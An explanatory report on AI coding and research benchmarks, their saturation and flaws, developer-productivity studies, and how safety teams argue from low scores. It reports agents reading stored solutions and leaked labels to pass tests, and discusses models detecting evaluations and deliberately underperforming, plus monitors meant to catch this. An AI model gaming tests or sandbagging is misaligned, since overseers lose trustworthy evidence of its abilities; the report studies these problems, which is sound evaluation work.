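Disarray's developers say it used leaked test labels. Leaked answers in the four contests with known leaks can add at most 5.3 points. Without any medals in those contests, Disarray would still score at least 72%, about 11 points more than the best agent with no declared leakage. Most of its lead must therefore come from something else, such as its use of four models, unless it found leaks that nobody has listed.

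The full MLE-bench still separates agents, especially on the high-complexity contests, where Disarray won medals in 71.1% of attempts and MLEvolve in 42.2%. MLE-bench Lite is closer to saturation. Disarray won medals in 20 of the 22 contests in every run. MLEvolve and PiEvolve are tied at 80.3%, and the next two agents without declared leakage are tied at 75.8%, a difference of one contest.

Faulty tasks may again explain some of the remaining failures. In the contest on magnetic interactions, the file of molecular structures lacks the molecules in the test set, so an agent must predict without information that the human contestants had. The test set of the rebuilt speech-recognition contest has far more kinds of answers than it should.

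### RE-Bench and PaperBench have few current scores

RE-Bench can't saturate at 100%, because its normalised score has no fixed maximum. At launch, whether agents or human experts scored higher depended on the time budget. *RE-Bench* (Wijk et al., 2025) found that the best agents scored four times as high as the experts when both had two hours per environment. With eight hours, the experts were narrowly ahead, and with 32 hours in total across several attempts, they scored twice as high as the best agent.

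The newest comparable scores come from Google DeepMind, which reported that the average on five of RE-Bench's seven tasks rose from 1.04 for Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025 to 1.27 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Because the average covers only five tasks, noise is a more immediate problem for comparing models than a ceiling on scores.

METR's time horizon, which drew many of its longest tasks from RE-Bench, has also reached the limit of what it can measure. R&D World reports that one estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol was 71 hours, with a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours.

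PaperBench has an even shorter record of comparable scores. The best score on the full benchmark in the original experiments of April 2025 was o1's 26.0%. Most later results cover OpenAI's set of ten papers or grade only the code, so they aren't directly comparable with that score.

Developers increasingly use their own tests. OpenAI's April 2026 system card for GPT-5.5 still includes MLE-bench under "AI Self-Improvement", but it adds Monorepo-Bench and an internal test of debugging research. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 16.2 points above GPT-5.5 on a new internal benchmark for self-improvement, but OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) still places the model below the "High" threshold in that category. Outsiders can't inspect the benchmark's tasks, so they can't judge how much the 16.2 points mean.

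Private tests can saturate too. In *Claude Opus 5*, a commentary on Anthropic's system card for that model, Zvi Mowshowitz called the autonomy evaluations "fully saturated" and complained that Anthropic now relied on impressions instead. When such tests saturate, a safety team loses the low scores that were its best evidence that a model was not dangerous.

### How developers left Verified and then Pro

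OpenAI announced on 23 February 2026 that it had stopped reporting Verified scores, and recommended that other developers do the same. Some kept reporting them. In R&D World's table, every Claude model has scores on both Verified and Pro, while GPT-5.5 has only a Pro score.

Evaluators gave different reasons for dropping SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI objected to unfair tests and contamination. CAIS moved its public dashboard to SWE-bench Pro because models were approaching the maximum score on Verified. Vals AI no longer runs Verified on new models and calls it saturated. Epoch AI keeps its results online with the label "Flawed". A benchmark can have both faulty tasks and scores near 100% if models have found ways to pass the faulty tasks.

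SWE-bench Pro remained the recommended replacement for about five months. In May 2026, Datacurve, a company that supplies coding data, published an audit of existing benchmarks. According to VentureBeat, Datacurve found that Claude had read the solutions stored in Pro's containers. Artificial Analysis removed Pro from its coding index in June, and OpenAI withdrew its recommendation in July.

Artificial Analysis has since changed its software-repair test twice more. It used Datacurve's DeepSWE from June to October 2026, then FrontierCode 1.1, then its own version of FrontierCode 2.0 from November. Each change may have improved the index, but scores from June can't be compared with scores from November. By contrast, Verified had been in use for a year and a half before OpenAI stopped using it.

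### What the successors make harder

DeepSWE requires longer fixes than SWE-bench Pro. ProPakistani (2026) reports that DeepSWE's reference solutions add an average of 668 lines across seven files, compared with 120 lines across five files for Pro, by Datacurve's count. GPT-5.5 led the first results. VentureBeat reports that agents that ran longer or cost more did not consistently solve more tasks.

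FrontierCode, from the coding-agent company Cognition, has a stricter standard of acceptance: a change is judged by whether a maintainer would merge it. In the version that Artificial Analysis uses, an attempt scores zero if it fails any essential check. Otherwise it scores between 70% and 100%, depending on less important criteria. Agents may use the internet, but they score zero if a scanner or a language model detects that they looked up the original fix. The 132 tasks are private.

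*ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Pigott, 2026) combines long repairs with short instructions. Its 100 tasks cover 87 open-source projects and 11 programming languages. Practising engineers wrote a change request for each task. The median request is 148 words long, and the median reference solution changes 471 lines. Writers added detailed requirements to the instructions in Pro, so ExpertCrowd-SWE probably leaves more for the agent to work out.

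Pigott also tried to prevent the grading errors that spoiled the earlier benchmarks. The reference solution has to score 1.0, and both the untouched project and a change that does nothing have to score 0. For nearly half of the tasks, the grader must also correctly grade other sample patches, including low-effort ones and ones designed to fool it. A patch can earn partial credit but has to pass certain essential checks.

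Seven models attempted every task five times in November 2026:

| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 67.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 63.7% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 46.5% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 40.0% |
| Qwen 3.8 Max, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Grok 4.6 | 32–34% |

The scores are well spread, and there is still room for improvement, since no model earned full credit in all five runs on 80 of the tasks. But Pigott chose the final tasks because they were difficult for current models, so the low scores are partly a result of the selection and don't show how often agents would fail at a typical change request. The two best systems, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, are both far from the maximum score, yet Opus 5.5's lead is not statistically significant even with five runs per task.

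Real-SWE uses code that isn't public. Its ten tasks come from codebases that Specific Labs, in *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026), licensed from companies, and involve work such as calculating taxes and migrating customers. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest score, 38.8%. Eight combinations of model and scaffold made 640 attempts in total, or eight attempts per task for each combination. The repetition reduces random variation between runs but doesn't make up for the small number of tasks. If an agent's success rate varied from task to task with a standard deviation of 35 points, the standard error from the choice of ten tasks would be

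35 / √10 ≈ 11 points

At least one of the newer tests, Terminal-Bench, has already come close to saturation. It gives agents a variety of command-line tasks. In June 2026, R&D World listed four models scoring between 82.7% and 88.0% on version 2.1, which has 89 tasks. With that many tasks, a score of 88% has a standard error of about 3.4 points, so most of these differences could be due to chance. Artificial Analysis replaced version 2.1 with a set of 66 harder tasks in September.

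The tests of AI research are further from saturation. In AIRS-Bench, agents beat the human state of the art in only four of 20 tasks. Owen (2026) answers "No" to the title question of *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, based on early evidence from Epoch AI's new InnovationEval.

The most ambitious plan is the OpenRSI Index, a preview of a benchmark in which agents try to improve on the methods people used to develop real AI models. Its sample tasks need between 5,815 and 20,864 hours on an H100 graphics processor per run. Even the smallest would occupy 242 processors for a full day. Tasks of that size should be hard to saturate, and they are much closer to the work AI companies do. But few evaluators could afford one run of each, let alone the repeated runs needed to tell two good agents apart.

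## How far scores carry over to real engineering and research

Harder tasks can keep a benchmark from saturating, but they don't make it resemble real work. *Ecological validity* is the degree to which benchmark results carry over to real work, and it can be low even when every task is graded correctly. For example, the Django username task has sound tests, but its bug report suggests the fix. An agent that passes might still fail if the report described only the symptoms.

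The four benchmarks differ from ordinary technical work in five main ways:

| | SWE-bench | MLE-bench | RE-Bench | PaperBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear goal | One issue to resolve | One metric to improve | One metric to improve | A given paper's results to reproduce |
| Quick feedback | The project's existing tests | A check of the file format | The actual score, in most environments | The agent's own results, which it can compare with the paper |
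| Small scope | In Verified, usually under an hour for an engineer | One contest, 24 hours | One problem, eight hours for people | One paper, days for people |
| Colleagues | None | None | None | None, only written clarifications from the paper's authors |
| Choice of question | None | None | None | None |

Most of these differences make the work easier. With a clear goal, the agent doesn't have to find out what a user wants. Quick feedback lets it correct mistakes by trial and error. Being given a research question spares it from spending months on a bad one of its own. Having no colleagues can also make the work harder, because although the agent has no reviewer to satisfy, it has nobody to ask for help.

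Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026) compare about two dozen benchmarks in *ResearchGym*. They rate MLE-bench and RE-Bench as only partly open to creative solutions, and judge that neither covers the full cycle of proposing, testing and revising an idea.

### Would maintainers merge the patches?

SWE-bench's tests don't measure code quality, which matters to a project's maintainers because they will have to maintain the code. METR (2026) paid four maintainers of scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest to review agents' patches for 95 issues in SWE-bench Verified. The patches came from five models, the newest of which was Claude Sonnet 4.5. Of the 296 patches, 265 had passed the hidden tests. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or an AI had written a patch, and METR asked them not to penalise missing tests.

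METR also had the maintainers review 47 of the original human patches, all of which the projects had merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these, so their decisions are evidently noisy or their standards have changed. METR therefore divided the agents' merge rates by 0.68. For example, an agent with 34% of its patches accepted gets an adjusted rate of 50%.

The adjusted merge rates were on average 24 points lower than the SWE-bench scores, and the unadjusted rates were 35 points lower. These gaps imply that agents passed the tests on about 58% of the issues, while maintainers would have merged a patch for about 23%, or 33% after the adjustment. The 68% figure has a standard error of about 7 points, which METR's confidence intervals leave out. If the true figure were 61% or 75%, the adjusted gap would be about 20 or 27 points, so merge rates would still be well below the benchmark scores.

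The maintainers' reasons for rejecting patches help separate grading errors from low ecological validity. If a patch passed the tests but didn't fix the issue or broke other code, the grader was wrong. Patches that worked but were verbose or ignored the project's conventions were graded correctly, but real projects require more than the tests check. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4, many patches went from failing the tests to failing only on quality, so the benchmark score rose while the share of patches that maintainers would merge barely changed.

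METR also found that merge rates improved 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores, but this result is fragile. When METR counted only models that were the best available at their release, the difference shrank to 4.1 points a year, with a standard error of 12.1.

The study assumes that maintainers would reject every patch that fails the tests. METR checked this on 27 issues and found one where a valid patch had failed. Aggarwal and Hu's estimates of unfair tests suggest that valid patches fail more often than that, which would narrow the gap by a few points.

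In an earlier and smaller study, METR (2025) tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 18 real tasks from two large repositories. The agent passed the maintainers' tests in 38% of its attempts, but none of the passing patches that METR's staff reviewed was ready to merge. METR's *Research Update* (2025) lists poor test coverage, formatting and general code quality as the obstacles. These tasks were much larger than those in SWE-bench Verified. The human solutions changed over 500 lines on average, compared with about 17 in the later study. A larger patch gives a reviewer more to object to, so the gap between passing tests and being ready to merge may grow with the size of the task.

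Code can also need more work after it is merged. Popescu, Gros and colleagues (2026) found in *Investigating Autonomous Agent Contributions in the Wild* that developers later rewrite or delete more of the code agents contribute to open-source projects than of the code people write.

METR's two studies show that a SWE-bench score of 60% doesn't mean an agent can finish 60% of a project's issues without human help. They don't show that agents are unable to write mergeable code, because the agents had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human programmer normally revises a patch after review. METR expects that better prompting would fix many of the quality problems.

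### Experienced developers with and without AI

A randomised trial can measure usefulness directly. In early 2025, METR had 16 experienced open-source developers list 246 tasks from their own projects, then randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. The developers expected AI to save them time, but tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed. The result also surprised METR's researchers, because the best agents at the time could already resolve 40–52% of the issues in SWE-bench Verified.

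The two findings are compatible. Maintainers who know their code can fix many problems faster than they can explain them to an agent and check its answer, and a patch that passes the tests may still need an hour of cleaning up.

METR began a second trial in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) gives these estimates:

| Trial | Developers | Change in working time with AI | Confidence interval |
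|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | 16 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Late 2025, returning participants | 10 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Late 2025, new participants | 47 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both later intervals include zero, and METR considers the estimates unreliable because of who took part and which tasks they submitted. Some developers declined to join because they no longer wanted to do half their work without AI. Of those who joined, 30–50% said they had held back some tasks to avoid doing them without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which made refusing easier.

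In a hypothetical example, a developer has ten tasks that each take ten hours without AI. AI makes no difference to eight of them and cuts the other two to one hour each, so the total falls from 100 hours to 82, a saving of 18%. If the developer keeps those two tasks out of the trial, the trial finds no saving.

METR therefore thinks the true speed-up is probably larger than its estimates, but calls the data very weak evidence of how much larger. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, a reanalysis, adjusted for the missing tasks and developers and estimated a speed-up of about 20%, using assumptions deliberately chosen to favour a high figure. That estimate could still miss developers who run several agents at once, because they worked on something else while an agent was busy and so had trouble reporting how long a task took.

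In its progress report, METR concludes that recent models, unlike those of early 2025, speed developers up materially, but that this kind of trial can no longer measure the effect. As AI tools improve, it becomes harder to find people who will work without them.

### More code, fewer finished products

Field data avoid the problem of persuading people to give up AI, but they lack random assignment. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company whose chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that engineers should double their output within a year. The company measured output by merged pull requests per engineer. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

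The average active developer went from 21.2 pull requests a month to 44.3, or 2.09 times as many. To estimate how much of this was due to AI, He et al. compared each developer's output before and after adopting it, relative to colleagues in the same month. Their preferred estimate is that AI raised output by a factor of 1.46, mostly through growing use over many months rather than an immediate jump. Two alternative methods put the average effect of adoption at only about 14% and 18%, and neither result was statistically significant at the 5% level. The researchers argue that these methods wrongly attribute some of AI's effect to general changes over time.

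The company had made the number of pull requests a target, but developers didn't just split their work into smaller ones. The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 changed lines, and the share that added features or fixed bugs rose. Developers therefore produced more code, but the study can't show how valuable it was.

Much of the extra work fell on reviewers, who each handled about twice as many pull requests as before. The share of pull requests with any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from about 39% to 21%, while the share with automated review rose to 84%. The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, which is evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, but this measure could miss slower damage. A merge in 2026 may also reflect a weaker human check than one in 2024, so merges are becoming a less reliable standard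 for judging agents.

Adopting AI raised output by about 44% in repositories created since 2022. In older repositories the estimated increase was 12%, which could be due to chance. Yet SWE-bench's tasks also come mainly from old, established projects, and agents now score above 90% on them. The difference may be that models have seen Django's code many times in training but have never seen the company's old code.

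*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub. It matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier. The table shows the combined effect of adopting autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone.

| Measure of output | Level after adoption, compared with no AI |
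|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

The effect shrinks at each step towards a finished product. Demirer and colleagues explain this with a model in which the work at each stage needs human effort at the next. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, which means that extra AI output is a poor substitute for human effort. If both inputs have equal weight (an assumption made here for simplicity), the model's formula for one stage is

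output = (½A⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

where A is what AI helps to produce, such as code, and H is the human effort that follows, such as review. When A and H are both 1, output is 1. Doubling A raises output to 1.21, and even an unlimited amount of A raises it only to 1.26. After that, only more human effort, or automation of the next stage, can help.

Releases are an imperfect measure, since one release can contain more new features than another. But Demirer and colleagues also looked at four app marketplaces, where the number of new apps rose but their total use in the first three months did not. Either the additional apps are not very good or users need longer to find them. The data don't cover software that companies build for their own use, which may well include much of what agents write.

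### Agents with an open research question

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents on questions for which no issue, metric or published answer existed. They used the central questions of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, but were not yet public. One question was how to control the personas that language models adopt, and the other was how to detect when a model for tabular data is receiving data unlike the data it was built for.

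An agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 in model credit, graphics processors and full web access to write a paper on each of two questions. The researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed the agent's papers as they would conference submissions. They rejected both, giving one a 2 out of 6 and the other a 1.

The agents handled the engineering well. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty GPU machines and ran hundreds of experiments, and needed outside help only with a bug in their scaffold. This surprised the researchers' collaborators. In a survey, nine of 11 had predicted that the agents would get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve.

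Their decisions about the research were much worse. In the persona project, the agent planned to compare three methods over 36 to 48 hours, but settled on the first after five hours because it had produced some positive results. In the other project, the agent abandoned six approaches within 14 hours based on small experiments. It spent the remaining days on a paper arguing that no such detector could work, a conclusion that one reviewer called "a huge leap".

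AI reviewers had pointed out many of the same faults during the work, and the agents' own reviewing tool never recommended acceptance. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims instead of starting again. Both finished with more than half of their credit unspent. An RE-Bench agent sees its score fall when an idea is bad, whereas these agents had to judge for themselves whether a negative result called for a better experiment or a new idea.

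Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the submissions, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that some of the study's leaders are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit. The study also had no human comparison, and a researcher with six days might have failed too, since the original authors had worked for months. But the agents didn't use the time and money they had, and the reviewers objected mainly to the choice of experiments, not to their number. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own scaffold, most of the same failures appeared, although this agent spent its $3,000 in just over two days.

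ResearchGym lies between this kind of study and an ordinary benchmark. Garikaparthi and colleagues took the code of five recent award-winning papers, removed each paper's new method and left the data, the older methods and the scoring program. The agent had to invent a better method and could check its score at any time. An agent with GPT-5 beat the older methods in only one of 15 runs, but in that run it also beat the paper's method. GPT-5 dates from 2025, so the success rate is probably higher now. The result still shows that an agent may be able to do research-level work long before it can do so reliably, and that being able to check its score doesn't by itself make it easy for an agent to invent a better method.

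### What developers report about their own research

AI companies have the most realistic evidence, because they can observe agents in their own labs. According to Kirgis and colleagues, Anthropic cites Claude's rising success rate in open-ended coding sessions as evidence that AI is starting to contribute to its own development. OpenAI has said that GPT-5.6 Sol helped train a smaller model, Luna, and saved its researchers several weeks.

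Both claims are self-reported. A language model judged whether Anthropic's sessions had succeeded, and neither company has given outsiders the records needed to check its claim. Kirgis and colleagues note that the 81-page system card for GPT-5.6 Sol doesn't mention its work on Luna. The models could also have saved weeks without replacing researchers, since people may have chosen the goal, noticed the mistakes and decided when the result was good enough.

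This evidence comes from real work, which benchmarks only approximate. But unlike in a benchmark, nobody has fixed in advance what counts as success, and there is no record of how long the same work would have taken without AI. Developers also have a commercial interest in reporting impressive figures, although a company that wants to avoid stricter safeguards has an interest in modest ones.

### How benchmarks can understate usefulness

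An agent with a mediocre score can still save a lot of work if its mistakes are cheap to discover. Suppose that a task takes an engineer T minutes, that checking an agent's attempt takes c minutes and that the attempt succeeds with probability p. If the engineer tries the agent first and does the task by hand when it fails, the expected working time is

c + (1 − p)T

For a 60-minute task with a 10-minute check and a 40% success rate, this comes to 46 minutes, a saving of almost a quarter. The agent is worth trying whenever p is greater than c/T. For an eight-hour task that takes half an hour to check, a success rate of just over 6% is enough. The calculation assumes that the engineer does other work while the agent runs and doesn't underestimate the checking time. The developers in METR's first trial may have underestimated it.

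Agents are also cheap. In April 2026, the company that He and colleagues studied spent an average of $856 per developer on Claude Code, about the cost of six hours of an engineer's time at the rate Kwa and colleagues assumed. A developer can run several agents at once for that money, which a benchmark score for one attempt doesn't reflect.

In practice, people also give agents much of the help that benchmarks leave out. They answer questions, notice when an agent is heading in the wrong direction and send back patches that need tidying. Many of the patches that METR's maintainers rejected only for quality might need just one round of comments. People can also use agents for work they wouldn't otherwise have done. In He and colleagues' study, the largest increase, about 86%, was among managers, most of whom had written little code before.

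Epoch AI examined 7,524 pull requests merged into OpenAI's public Codex repository between April 2025 and June 2026. On a small but growing share of their working days, individual contributors produced changes that three AI models estimated would have taken an experienced developer more than 24 hours without AI. Nobody measured these times, so the estimates could be well off, but they suggest that some people get far more out of agents than the averages from METR's trials indicate.

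### From a poor score to a safety conclusion

Safety teams have used benchmarks mainly to argue that a model is not yet dangerous. For the automation of AI research, the argument runs as follows:

1. *Representative tasks.* An agent that could replace AI researchers would be able to do the benchmark's tasks.
2. *Enough elicitation.* The evaluators gave the agent the scaffold, tools, time and number of attempts it needed to show what it can do.
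3. *No deliberate underperformance.* The agent tried to succeed.
4. *A poor result.* The agent did badly, and the grader was right about it.

Therefore, the agent can't yet replace AI researchers.

The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject one of the premises.

The premise that the tasks are representative is fairly modest, because the benchmark only has to cover a part of research that any replacement for a researcher must be able to do. Repairing code and speeding up training scripts are good candidates. Answering open-ended research questions is, surprisingly, a less certain candidate, because much progress in AI may come from improving things that a program can measure. Kirgis and colleagues concede that the skills they tested may not be the ones that matter for faster AI development. The premise also applies only to replacing researchers. An agent that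 fails the tasks may still make human researchers much faster, so a safety team worried about that speedup needs other evidence.

The argument has failed most often on elicitation. On PaperBench, a scaffold that kept o1 working nearly doubled its score. In Kirgis and colleagues' pilot runs, Claude wrote considerably worse papers without extended reasoning, and two-thirds of the collaborators they surveyed thought scaffold limits might explain a failure in the final runs. They repeated the experiment with another model and scaffold, which makes this explanation less likely but can't rule it out, since the next scaffold may be better.

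The number of attempts matters too. If an agent succeeded in one of every 15 independent runs, as GPT-5 did on ResearchGym, then 50 runs at a similar task would include at least one success with a probability of

1 − (14/15)⁵⁰ ≈ 97%

ResearchGym's scoring program would identify the successful run, and each run costs about $10 to $20. A 7% average success rate is poor for an assistant, but it is weak evidence that a laboratory with a large budget couldn't get the work done by running the agent many times. Evaluators who want to rule out a capability should therefore report the best of many attempts, especially on tasks that are scored automatically.

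The premise that the agent tried to succeed is harder to accept now than it was for the models of 2023. METR reports that AI systems typically detect when they are being tested and behave better as a result, and warns that capable models may also deliberately underperform on tests of ability. METR uses automated monitors to catch cheating and such underperformance, and has begun to study how well models can reason about tampering with an evaluation. A monitor that finds nothing is reassuring only if it would have caught a model that was hiding its ability well. This is hardest to establish for the most capable models, which are the ones the argument is meant to clear.

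A poor score is strong evidence of inability only if the agent still scores poorly across several scaffolds and many attempts, and a search finds no signs that it is holding back. The evidence is even stronger if the agent fails by a wide margin, because a small improvement in the scaffold would not change the conclusion.

### Why a high score doesn't show that an agent can automate research

The premises above don't imply that an agent that does well on the benchmark can replace researchers. Even if every replacement for a researcher must be able to repair code, an agent could have that ability and still lack others the job requires. The conclusion would need a much stronger premise, that the benchmark's tasks include everything essential in a researcher's job.

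Kirgis and colleagues' agents completed all the engineering that RE-Bench and PaperBench are meant to test, but couldn't decide which experiments would answer the research question. The length of the project was probably not the difficulty, because in earlier work by several of the same researchers, an agent with a similar scaffold built and published an iPhone app without help.

Demirer and colleagues' model may provide a further reason. If AI research also consists of stages that depend on one another, automating the coding would speed up research only until choosing experiments, checking results or waiting for computing power became the bottleneck. But their elasticity comes from ordinary software, and AI research may be different, because a laboratory that can score most experiments automatically needs less human review than an app developer does.

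### What developers rely on instead

The best models now do well on most of the tests where models once scored low, so developers have moved to a mix of other evidence.

Google DeepMind still reports RE-Bench scores, but its models now beat the reference solutions on average. Its safety conclusion therefore depends on judging how much of a researcher's job the tasks leave out. OpenAI uses internal tests of self-improvement, Amazon has asked METR to read transcripts of its models' work, and Anthropic, according to Mowshowitz, falls back on impressions. Reading transcripts can reveal why an agent failed, but it takes experts' time and produces no score that others can reproduce.

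METR, an outside evaluator, also relied on the trend when it judged GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI model from late 2025, to be a low-risk improvement on its predecessor. It estimated the model's time horizon at 2 hours and 42 minutes, which was in line with earlier progress and far shorter than the months a research project takes. It also found no important change in how OpenAI had built or trained the model. This reasoning is much weaker for the newest models, because METR can't measure their horizons reliably, and even a steady trend stops being reassuring once horizons reach a dangerous level. METR published the evaluation under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the text.

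Agents could again score low in studies like that of Kirgis and colleagues, which use tasks closer to the job in question. These studies are slow and expensive because each needs an unpublished paper and its authors' time. Their results also depend on the reviewers' judgement about whether to reject a paper. Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat the study with more papers and with GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5. Anthropic has deliberately limited Fable 5's abilities in AI research, so a poor result from the public version would be weak evidence of what the unrestricted model can do inside the company.
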